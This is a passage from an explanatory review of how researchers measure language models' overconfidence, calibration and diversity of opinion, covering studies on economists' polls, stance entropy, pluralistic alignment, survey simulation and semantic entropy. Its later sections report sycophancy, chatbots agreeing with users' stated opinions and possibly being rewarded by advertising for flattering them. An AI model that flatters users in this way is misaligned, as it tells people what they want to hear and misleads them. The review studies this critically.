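To vary only the difficulty, the team asked models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. On average, the models stated 34% for the one-year margin, when the true probability was about 10%, and 81% for the twenty-year margin, when it was 92%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed the true probability much more closely than the others, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. Part of that advantage may come from memory, since about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed clear signs of specific values from the official mortality tables.

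The best-known result on post-training and calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report, which showed that the base model's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training weakened the match. Tao and colleagues found the reverse in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, where the post-trained versions were better calibrated than the base versions on all three readings of certainty. OpenAI measured certainty by the probability of each answer option, while Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, so their score also reflects how predictable the phrasing is. Post-training could still raise certainty where human raters prefer assured answers, but whether that harms calibration depends on how certain the model was before.

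### Overprecision, overestimation and overplacement

*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that the term covers. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did, overplacement is exaggerating how much better you are than other people, and overprecision is being too certain that you know the truth.

Asking a model "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" cannot separate overprecision from overestimation, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has this limitation. A researcher can separate the two by asking a model how many of 100 questions it got right and how sure it is of that number. If it replies "almost certainly between 58 and 62" and the true score is 70, it has underestimated its score but has also been overprecise.

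*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) tests for overprecision directly. Respondents express their certainty as a distribution over possible answers, and Moore calculates its mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the values from their mean. A respondent is overprecise if this deviation is smaller than that of the true distribution. For example, suppose a model expects either 49,000 or 51,000 cars a day in the city centre, with equal probability, but the real count is 45,000 on half the days and 55,000 on the others. The model is overprecise because its deviation is 1,000 and the true one is 5,000, even though its average is correct.

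Moore posted the design in April 2026 on a platform where researchers collect forecasts of a study's results. As of early October, he does not appear to have published the results.

The way a question is asked may itself affect certainty. Hu and Simmons (2023) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports games or other participants' preferences. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, asking people for a belief distribution usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. If models don't react the same way, the question format could explain part of any difference between people and models.

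Overplacement is harder to apply to models because it needs a comparison with others. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person, and compared their overconfidence in these roles with their overconfidence when answering as themselves. Each model therefore played the "others" itself. The certainty it stated followed stereotypes about the roles, so the test may measure how a model portrays a layperson more than how it ranks itself.

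### Questions without a correct answer

None of these scores works for a value question, such as whether the city should charge the fee, because such a question has no agreed answer to score against. To call a model overconfident about it, a researcher needs a substitute for the correct answer, and every available substitute changes what the score measures.

One option is to score the factual claims in the answer. An argument for the fee may include claims that traffic fell in other cities or that most drivers could take a bus, and a researcher can check both. This detects confident errors used to support an opinion. It does not assess the step from the facts to the recommendation, such as weighing cleaner air against a shopkeeper's lost trade. It also does not penalise omissions, so an answer can contain only true claims, each stated with suitable certainty, and still present a disputed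 conclusion as settled.

One advantage of forecasts is that their outcomes cannot already be in the training data. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel, Carnegie Mellon University) describes a study in which people and four models estimated how well they would do at tasks such as predicting American football games and Academy Awards. Both tended to overestimate their performance. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) reports the opposite error, excessive caution, in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting systems, though a company blog post about "rare examples" can't show how common this is. Forecasts also can't settle every question about a policy. If the council rejects the fee, nobody will learn whether it would have cut traffic, and even if the council adopts it and traffic falls, people can still reasonably disagree about whether it was fair.

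A third method compares a model's certainty only with the stability of its own answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits an answer into separate assertions, has a second model rate how decisive the wording is, and compares each assertion with further answers to the same prompt. A model scores badly if it sounds certain about a claim and then contradicts it in the next conversation. This works for value questions too, and it detects a real mismatch between tone and behaviour. But the method measures whether the wording reflects the model's own consistency, not whether the certainty is justified, so a model that opposes the fee every time, and always "without question", gets a perfect score.

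Researchers can also ask a model to predict how people will answer. A survey can check the claim that "about 60% of residents support the fee", even though whether to support it is a question of values. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from -4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). After rating a scenario, each model estimated how much people's ratings would vary and how confident it was in its own rating. The models predicted human disagreement relatively well but were poor at judging when their own ratings were likely to be off.

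Here "off" means far from the average human rating, so the standard is still popularity. A model may also correctly estimate that opinion is evenly split and still call one side obviously right. Both results are worth reporting together, because they show that the model's certainty doesn't come from underestimating the disagreement.

### Economists as the standard

Expert opinion looks like a stronger standard than public opinion. In *Silicon Experts*, a working paper from Boğaziçi University, Gürdal and Torul (2026) used a long-running poll that asks prominent academic economists whether they agree with a proposition and how confident they are. The poll supplied 885 propositions and 45,983 responses from 2011 to 2026. Gürdal and Torul told 15 models to answer as an expert academic economist. Each model had to choose one of five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give one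 or two sentences of reasoning, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. This design records position and certainty separately, although the model has already chosen a position when it rates its confidence.

The models chose one of the two outer options in 2.8% of their answers, compared with about 20% for economists who took a position or chose "uncertain". Yet when asked separately about confidence, the models averaged 7.5 out of 10 and the economists 5.8. Gürdal and Torul treat "strongly agree" as a signal of conviction and conclude that the models suppress it, but the models' higher confidence ratings suggest otherwise. On the -2 to +2 scale, the published shares imply a stance extremity of 0.90 for the models and 0.94 for the economists. These values are close because the models also chose "uncertain" about half as often as the economists.

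The table shows one recent model from each developer. Certainty is the confidence rating converted to a percentage, and accuracy is the share of answers that match the panel's most common vote.

| Respondent | Certainty | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 5.4 | 0.218 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 3.8 | 0.061 | 0.238 |
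| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 6.0 | 0.101 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 61.2% | 19.2 | 0.192 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.7% | 51.6% | 21.0 | 0.212 | 0.296 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 38.9 | 0.391 | 0.396 |

Grok 4.1 averaged 8.4 out of 10 in certainty and had the lowest accuracy of the 15 models, at 45.2%. Gürdal and Torul write in their conclusion that "several" models had certainty above 80% and accuracy well below 50%, but only Grok 4.1 fits that description in the averages across all questions. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so the figures don't describe later models.

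"Accuracy" here means agreement with the economists' most common answer, as the paper cautions. If 40% of the economists choose "agree" and the rest are split among the other options, every other answer counts as wrong, including "strongly agree". When answers one step away also count as correct, Grok 4.1's score rises to 78%, still the lowest in the study. The economists themselves match their panel's most common answer only 52.4% of the time, and those who report the highest confidence match it less often than those who report moderate confidence. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the most confident economists tend to hold minority views. The score counts these views as errors even if they are right.

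This also explains why 13 of the 15 models have a lower ECE than the economists. A model that has learned the conventional view will score well when answers are graded against that view. Its lower ECE does not show that it is better than an economist at estimating how reliable a particular argument is.

Converting confidence ratings into probabilities is another assumption, because the prompt did not say that 8 out of 10 should mean an 80% chance of matching the most common vote. An economist could be 80% sure that a tariff is harmful and still expect most of the panel to disagree. The 38.9-point gap therefore shows that Grok 4.1 was far more confident than its agreement with the panel would warrant, but it does not show how often Grok 4.1 was wrong about the economy.

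In another test in the same paper, which needs no answer key, Gürdal and Torul checked whether each model became less certain when the economists disagreed more. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the economists' votes on the five-point scale. For each additional point of standard deviation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's certainty fell by 25 percentage points and Grok 4.1's by 7. Grok 4.1 also used few of the available confidence ratings. Their entropy was 1.47 bits, compared with 3.17 for the economists' ratings and a maximum of 3.32 for a ten-point scale. Grok 4.1's confidence ratings alone therefore gave little indication of whether a question was settled or divided the profession.

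## Measuring how many opinions a model expresses

Entropy can show how few stances a model takes, just as it can show how few confidence ratings it uses. The result depends on whether a researcher looks for variety within one answer, across repeated answers, across assigned viewpoints or across models. A model can gain variety at one of these levels while losing it at another.

### The effective number of stances

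The formula for stance entropy also works with natural logarithms, which give the result in nats instead of bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Exponentiating the entropy in nats gives a figure that is easier to interpret:

effective number of stances = exp(-Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

This is the number of equally common stances that would have the same entropy as the model's answers. It is 1 if every answer takes the same stance and 2 if the answers split evenly between two.

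Suppose a researcher asks a base model sixteen times whether the city should charge drivers the entry fee. Eight answers are yes, six are no and two give arguments for both sides. The entropy is -(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.375 ln 0.375 + 0.125 ln 0.125) = 0.97 nats, or 2.65 effective stances. The post-trained version answers yes once and gives arguments for both sides fifteen times, so its entropy is 0.23 nats, or 1.26 effective stances.

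| Measure | 8 yes, 6 no, 2 both | 1 yes, 15 both |
|---|---|---|
| Stance entropy (nats) | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Effective number of stances | 2.65 | 1.26 |
| Average number of sides argued per answer | 1.13 | 1.94 |
| Answers that include the case against the fee | 50% | 94% |
| Stance extremity, if every yes or no is mild | 0.88 | 0.06 |

The post-trained model's answers vary less, but someone who asks it only once is much more likely to read the case against the fee.

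Small samples tend to understate diversity. If a model opposes the fee in 10% of its answers, that view will be absent from 59% of five-answer samples and 19% of sixteen-answer samples. Comparing two models therefore requires the same number of answers from each.

### Varied wording and varied opinion

To calculate stance entropy, a person or a model first has to sort the answers into stances. Many studies skip this step and compare the texts directly. Some count shared words, and others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Studies usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

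Neither method measures opinion directly. "Charge drivers, because the air is filthy" and "A congestion fee would cut pollution" share almost no words but take the same stance. Adding "not" to an answer can reverse its stance while barely changing its wording.

An experiment in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* shows that the two kinds of measure can give very different results. Fifteen models wrote metaphors on twelve topics, using a plain request and several reworded ones. When the prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of dimensions that the pooled embeddings occupied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But when another language model sorted the metaphors by central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea did make up a smaller share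 of the metaphors. The sorting is also uncertain, because the share of metaphors that the sorting model could not classify roughly doubled.

Wording can also become more uniform while content does not. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. Two programs counted as equivalent if they produced the same output on every test input. Preference-trained models wrote code with less varied vocabulary and structure, but overall their programs were no less varied in what they computed.

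Programs are convenient for such a test because a computer can run them, but researchers comparing opinions have to judge which differences matter. For example, "charge everyone" and "charge only lorries" might count as one stance in a study of road pricing in general, but as two in a study of this particular fee.

### One balanced answer or many different ones

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, provide names for two kinds of diversity that the example of the sixteen answers brings into conflict. A model has Overton pluralism if its response sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a specified population does. (They also define steerable pluralism,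 which is faithfulness to a perspective that the prompt requests.)

The two kinds need different evidence. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Overton target as a set of viewpoints that somebody has collected or checked, with no need for frequencies. The distributional target is

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the model's probability of answer *y* to question *x*, and P_H is the share of people in group *g* who give that answer. A researcher can only estimate P_H, usually from a survey.

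High entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model has distributional pluralism. If 90% of residents support the fee and 10% oppose it, they have 1.38 effective stances. A model that splits its answers evenly has 2, so it is more diverse than the residents but represents them badly. A model that always argues for both sides can't match the residents either, although it may be better for someone who wants advice. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may not be able to satisfy both definitions.

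In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found that shift in Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. They used ConflictingQA, a set of 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. The base model and its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat, each answered every question five times. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", where "other" covered replies that were off-topic or did not answer the question.

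Most of the base model's answers said yes or no. Llama 2 Chat answered "both" far more often, so its position was more balanced and its individual answers covered more views. However, its five answers to the same question agreed with one another more often. Measuring extremity in this data would therefore show that the model had become more moderate, while measuring entropy would show that it had lost diversity.

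The base model also moved in this direction when Lake and colleagues put three examples of good answers in the prompt, without further training. Some of the difference between a base model and a chat model may therefore come from how each interprets a question given without examples.

Sorting five answers into four categories gives a coarse measure, because the entropy can take only six values. The calculation also counts "other" as a stance. If the two "both" answers in the first set of sixteen had been off-topic and labeled "other", the entropy would still be 0.97 nats, or 2.65 effective stances. Without them, the remaining fourteen answers have 1.98 effective stances. Base models often give off-topic answers, so it helps to calculate entropy both with and without them.

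The "both" label has the opposite problem. It can hide variety, because two answers that argue for both sides may use entirely different arguments or lean in different directions. Covering two sides also falls short of Overton pluralism if there are more than two reasonable answers. Balance is not always desirable, either. For example, ConflictingQA includes a question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of "reasonable" answers leads to false balance.

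### Whether the lost answers were worth keeping

Lake and colleagues argue that post-training removed little of value. They attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to filtering out irrelevant or unhelpful content and gathering the useful points into one longer answer. They tested this on 50 open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history. For each answer from Llama 2 Chat, they drew five from the base model. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered the content of each base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful.

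Helpfulness ratings are a questionable way to choose which answers to include when counting a model's opinions. On ConflictingQA, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and Llama 2 Chat's averaged 412. A blunt 37-word answer may get a low rating even if it is the only one that argues wholeheartedly against the fee, so filtering by rating could remove that view from the count.

The rating may also be least reliable on responses that people disagree about, where it matters most. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 model responses to open-ended requests. Scores from language models acting as judges matched the average human rating less closely when the human raters disagreed with each other.

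The programming tasks of Shypula and colleagues avoid this problem because a program counts as usable if it runs without errors and returns an output on every test. Their results support half of the argument. Among usable programs, preference-trained models produced less variety, so the training had removed some good alternatives along with the bad ones. But these models wrote so many more usable programs that their usable output as a whole was more varied than that of base models or models trained only on example answers.

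They found a similar overall gain in short stories, where another language model judged quality. The score for a pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings, multiplied by one minus their similarity. Two stories from a base model, each with a quality of 0.4 and with a similarity of 0.2, would score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.13. Two stories from a post-trained model, each with a quality of 0.9 and with a similarity of 0.5, would score about 0.41. The second pair is less varied but scores three times as high because it is better written. This score is a reasonable way to choose a writing assistant, but it cannot show whether the model still expresses minority opinions.

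For that, a researcher needs to know which opinions people hold. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 sets of human responses to surveys, moral dilemmas, economic games and similar tasks, and tested how well 45 models could predict the share of people who chose each option. Their score is

S = 100 × (1 - TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U is an equal split across all options. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an equal split scores 0. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, so its error was about 59% of the equal split's.

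In 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as human disagreement grew and disappeared when entropy reached about 80% of its maximum, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more evenly divided questions, the post-trained models did worse than their base models. Hu and colleagues estimate that the narrower predictions after post-training lowered scores by 1.7 points on average, while its other effects, probably better instruction-following, raised them by 6.5.

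The size of the loss on divided questions is hard to interpret. If people split 55 to 45 and a model predicts 65 to 35, it scores -100. If they split 95 to 5 and it predicts 85 to 15, it scores 78, although both predictions are off by ten points. This scaling does not change which of two models does better on a given question, but it gives errors on evenly divided questions much more weight in an average.

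Hu and colleagues also collected predictions from the two groups of models differently. They took the base models' predictions from their probabilities for each option, but asked the post-trained models to state percentages. They chose stated percentages because post-trained models predicted better that way, so the choice probably did not cause the loss on divided questions. But the benchmark therefore tests how well a post-trained model can estimate human disagreement. A model could state that 55% of people support the fee, score well, and still support the fee in all its own answers.

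Sorensen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice questions with people's answers. Most of the post-trained models they tested were further from the human distributions than their base models were. Together with the results on divided questions, this makes it unlikely that all the lost variety was poor content. However, a model cannot argue for both sides in a multiple-choice answer, so these questions can show a loss of distributional pluralism but not a gain in Overton pluralism. The optimistic account may still be right for a model that gives advice in long answers, though it is much less convincing for one that stands in for survey respondents.

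### Opinions written for assigned groups

Researchers who simulate a survey usually tell a model whom to imitate, so the variety of opinions depends on how much the model's answers change from one person to the next. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) described 978 respondents from a December 2024 national survey to six models. They gave each person's age, race, sex, education, income, ideology, party, region and religiosity, and asked 20 of the survey's questions, including how worried the person was about global warming. On average, the models' answers had 27.9% less variance than the respondents' answers.

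Part of that reduction follows from the study's design. Each model answered each question once per profile, and five of the six ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable answer. Such a model gives the same answer for any two people with identical profiles, although real people with identical profiles often disagree. Kim and colleagues report that raising the temperature had almost no effect on the variance, but they tested this without profiles in the prompt.

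Having so little information in each profile probably also narrows the range of answers, as in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. But a good predictor should still get the averages of large groups right, so it is more telling that the models in the climate study understated the differences between groups. They generally overestimated concern about the climate in the less concerned groups and underestimated it in the more concerned ones.

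Chance could account for some of this pattern too. If a small group in the survey happens to include unusually unconcerned people, even an accurate predictor will seem to overestimate the group's concern. The models also widened the gap between moderates and very conservative respondents instead of compressing it. Relative to moderates, they underestimated very conservative respondents' concern by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

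The models also made women more concerned than men among White, Hispanic and Black respondents alike. In the survey, this was true of White and Hispanic respondents, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. Comparing only the overall averages for men and women would miss this error. However, the survey had only 105 Black respondents, so the difference between Black men and women is uncertain, and results for smaller subgroups, such as very conservative Black men, are based on very few people.

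Hu and colleagues also found that leading models predict specific groups less well than whole populations. Among five models, the average loss ranged from 1.3 to 4.6 points on their scale. The loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and only 1.2 for groups defined by gender. They selected questions on which groups differ strongly, so losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller. A lower score does not show that a model made the groups too similar, because exaggerating their differences would also lower it. To tell these errors apart, a researcher can divide the gap between two groups' simulated averages by the gap between their real ones. The ratio is below 1 if the model made the groups too similar and above 1 if it exaggerated their difference.

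### The same answer from different models

People who distrust one chatbot's opinion can ask another, but this only helps if the second might give a different answer. Researchers can check this by calculating the effective number of stances both for each model and for all the models' answers pooled together. For example, if six models each split evenly between yes and no, each model has two effective stances and so does the pool, and a user can find the other view by asking the same model again. If three of the models always answer yes and the other three always answer no, the pool still has two effective stances but each model has only one, so a user has to change models to find the other view.

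Jiang and colleagues compared the texts that different models wrote. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from every model. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average cosine similarity between two models' responses was between 0.71 and 0.82. Responses from the same model were even more similar. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

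Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired responses had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but they caution that this is not a matched baseline. Most of those pairs answer different requests, so low similarity is expected. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* proposes a stricter comparison, using pairs that answer the same request but express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the raw similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Some convergence remains beyond that, but there is still no human baseline for it.

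Sorting the responses by content shows more clearly how varied they are. When fifteen models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. The effective number of comparisons was still 6.23, because some models listed several metaphors in one response. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. The river accounted for 85% of those responses, but 1.86 on its own could suggest two nearly equal groups. The share of the most common answer should therefore accompany the effective number.

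Similar wording, such as a shared use of river imagery, is weak evidence that models share political views. Jiang and colleagues drew their hundred requests from a collection in which more than half of the requests involve creative writing. Bruinsma and colleagues tested opinions more directly, using Swedish election issues. Their six models differed widely in how often they took a side, although all tended not to oppose proposals.

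## When one measurement is mistaken for another

When a model gives the same answer every time, a researcher can mistake that uniformity for an extreme position, a moderate one or a confident one, depending on which number they calculate. Tone, answer formats and token probabilities cause similar mistakes. A few extra calculations or prompts usually reveal them.

### Uniformity read as extremity

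Suppose 55% of a city's residents mildly support the entry fee (+1) and 45% mildly oppose it (-1), while a model answers +1 every time. The model's answers are as mild as the residents', so stance extremity is 1.0 for both. The two differ in stance entropy, which is 0.99 bits for the residents and 0 for the model. A chart of average positions would still place the model far out on the pro-fee side, because its average lean is 1.00 and the residents' is 0.10.

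The distortion grows when researchers add up answers to many questions. Suppose the residents answer ten yes-or-no questions about restricting cars, and on each question 60% say yes, independently of their other answers. If yes counts as +1 and no as -1, the average resident scores +2. A model that always gives the majority answer scores +10, which only 0.6% of residents would match. That total is rare because few residents give the majority answer every time, even though it is the most popular answer to each question. Real people's answers are correlated, so more people would score +10, but the model would still look more extreme than the typical person.

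Calculating extremity from individual answers for both the model and people avoids this mistake. If extremity matches and only the lean differs, the model's answers are more uniform than people's but no more extreme.

A comparison between models can also mistake one measurement for another. Chalmers University of Technology singled out Grok because it deviated on migration, crime and gender. A model can stand out either because it takes stronger positions or because the others have converged.

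### Uniformity read as moderation

Averages can also make uniform opinions look moderate. Suppose five users have stances on the fee of -2, -1, 0, +1 and +2, which gives an extremity of 1.2. If talking to a chatbot halved every stance, extremity would fall to 0.6. If it moved all five users to -0.5, extremity would fall to 0.5. Both outcomes look like depolarisation, and the second looks slightly better, even though it leaves only one opinion where halving would have kept five in their original order.

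This confusion could arise with Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 Financial Times analysis, which concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extremes. According to the news site Hvylya, the analysis covered 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users. Half of the users had personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and half had no political background. Burn-Murdoch also matched simulated users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots partisans prefer.

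In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes how the analysis converted these conversations into a change of opinion:

new stance = 0.8 × (user's initial stance) + 0.2 × (chatbot's stance).

If this description is right, the formula itself produces much of the reported pattern. Suppose a chatbot takes a stance of -0.5 with everyone, where negative numbers now mean left-wing. The five users move to -1.7, -0.9, -0.1, +0.7 and +1.5. Most of them shift left, and the hardliners on both sides move towards the centre, which is the pattern Burn-Murdoch reports for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. A chatbot that always takes a stance of +0.5 produces the mirror image, which is the pattern he reports for Grok.

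The formula also cannot make a user at the end of the scale more extreme, because it averages two numbers between -2 and +2. If the analysis combined topics into a single index, hardliners may have started short of the end, but they would still have become more extreme only if the chatbot's answers were more extreme than their own. The main empirical finding is therefore that chatbots' answers are, on average, less extreme than hardliners' opinions.

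The method can distinguish halving from a pull towards -0.5 because halving leaves a neutral user in place, whereas a pull towards -0.5 moves that user left. Burn-Murdoch reports a slight leftward nudge for most people, so his result fits a pull towards one shared position better than an even softening of every view. But the method can't show how much disagreement would survive, because that depends on the 80% weight, which the researcher chose. If a chatbot takes the same stance with everyone, the formula leaves 80% of the distance between any two users after one conversation, and would leave 11% after ten such conversations in a row.

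To test whether people's opinions still differ as much after talking to a chatbot, a researcher would need real users to report their stances before and after the conversation. The researcher would compare the spread of the two sets of stances as well as their average distance from neutral. In the simulation, the most informative figure would be the spread of the chatbot's own stances across users with different politics.

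Burn-Murdoch also writes that chatbots steer people towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances", but an expert-aligned stance can be extreme. He found that chatbots almost never agree with claims of rigged elections or of a link between vaccines and autism. On the vaccine claim, the expert-aligned answer is "strongly disagree", which has an extremity of 2. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) summarises the article's view of AI as "elitist and technocratising", which fits this finding better than "moderate" does. In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, Kotran (2026) says the simulation inspired his argument that chatbots draw people towards better sources because developers build them for business customers who need accuracy. But better information doesn't necessarily bring people closer together on policy.

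Rosen-Birch's strongest objection in UnHerd is to the 20% weight. He says Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science* that tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and that the study doesn't support a universal shift of that size. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that training some of the chatbots for persuasion made them up to 51% more convincing, and that certain prompts increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. An ordinary chatbot may therefore deserve a smaller weight, which would reduce the size of the effect but not change its direction. With a weight of 5%, for example, a user at -2 would move only to -1.925.

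Two of his other objections are weaker. He argues that persuading a language model doesn't show whether a person would be persuaded, but by his own account the calculation used only the simulated user's opening position, so no simulated user had to be persuaded. He also writes that the article ignores sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, but the article reports that the result holds after accounting for sycophancy, even when the chatbot knows the user's politics. His objection to the label "centre-right" for Grok, which once called itself "MechaHitler", is stronger, because a moderate average can conceal occasional extreme answers.

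Sycophancy is well documented. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots opinionated statements and found that all of them tended to agree, to different degrees. Under the averaging formula, however, a chatbot that matches the user's stance doesn't change it. Only a chatbot that takes a more extreme stance than the user, as in the intensification that *Stance Drift* tests for, would make the user more extreme.

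Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026), reply to the moderation thesis by pointing to incentives. They note that OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in early 2026 and that Google plans to do the same in Gemini. Social media companies that depended on advertising amplified divisive posts because these held people's attention. They expect advertising to reward chatbots that flatter in the same way. They add that the studies in which chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs used systems designed to challenge the user with evidence.

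This is a prediction about future products, so it doesn't contradict a measurement of current ones. It also concerns rising certainty and hostility rather than changes in stance. Brady and Finkel fear that users will become "further convinced of the idiocy and turpitude" of their opponents. A flattering chatbot could leave someone's stance at +1 but make them much surer of it, and the average stance would not change.

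### Uniformity read as confidence

Engineers often treat agreement among a model's repeated answers as a sign of confidence. In self-consistency, a technique from 2022, a model works through the same problem several times and the most common final answer is selected. The share of attempts that reach this answer can serve as a confidence score, so eight matching answers out of ten give 80%.

Self-consistency works best when answers are short enough to compare directly. For longer answers, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Their method groups answers with the same meaning into clusters, putting two answers together if a second model judges that each entails the other. It then calculates entropy from each cluster's share of the answers. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the city's first tram ran. Seven answers give 1901, in various phrasings,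 two give 1911 and one gives 1899. The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. If all ten answers gave 1901, it would be zero.

Using semantic entropy to measure uncertainty assumes that a model repeats what it has learned and varies its answers when it is guessing. This is reasonable for a base model asked about facts, but post-training can make a guess as repeatable as a fact. If answers to a value question are clustered by stance, semantic entropy is the same as stance entropy, which measures how much the stance varies between answers rather than how unsure the model is. A model that replies "I lean slightly towards the fee, but it's a close call" ten times has an entropy of zero, although every answer expresses uncertainty.

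In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026; not the Liu who led *Stance Drift*) studied this problem using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A post-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B answered each of 790 questions ten times. In the main analysis, all ten answers fell into one cluster for 40% of the questions. For example, the model always replied that watermelon seeds pass through the body harmlessly when asked what happens to someone who eats them.

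Other papers sometimes cite this result as a range. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, write that 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produce a single cluster of meaning after alignment, a common name for post-training. The two figures come from two ways of grouping answers to the same 790 questions, not from different models. The 40% figure comes from grouping answers that share enough two-letter sequences, which measures wording. The 79% figure comes from grouping answers with similar embeddings.

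Liu got a much lower figure with mutual entailment, the method closest to the one Kuhn and colleagues used. When he sorted answers to the first 200 questions this way, only 6 to 9% of the questions had a single cluster, compared with 28.5% when he sorted by two-letter sequences. He argues that the entailment models separate answers that differ only in minor details. That may be true, but he also checked 30 questions whose answers the embeddings had placed in one cluster, and on average only 19% of the comparisons showed mutual entailment. The claim that most questions yield a single meaning therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same meaning.

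Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Requiring answers to be more similar before grouping them should produce more clusters, and so fewer questions whose answers all fall into one cluster. Yet Liu reports that the share of these single-cluster questions rose from 28% to 55% as the required letter-pair similarity rose from 0.3 to 0.5. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, he reports a share of 1% in a 200-question test that required a similarity of 0.4, and 63% in a 30-question test that required 0.6. The exact percentages need replication before anyone relies on them.

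The comparison between models is more informative because it used the same sorting method throughout. On the same 200 questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1% of questions with Qwen3's base model and 28.5% with the post-trained version. The average number of clusters per ten answers fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Among other post-trained models, the share of questions with a single cluster ranged from 0.5% for Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, to 5.5% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to post-trained models in general.

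The share also depends on how long the answers are. The main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising this limit to 200 reduced the share from 32% to 8%. Part of that fall occurs simply because longer answers have more room for different wording.

Liu then tested whether entropy could identify wrong answers. His score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Where all ten answers form one cluster, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so its score must be 0.5. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which needs only one answer, scored 0.603 on those questions, which is better than guessing but still weak. Liu's labels for right and wrong also came from a small language model that agreed only moderately with the benchmark's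 reference answers.

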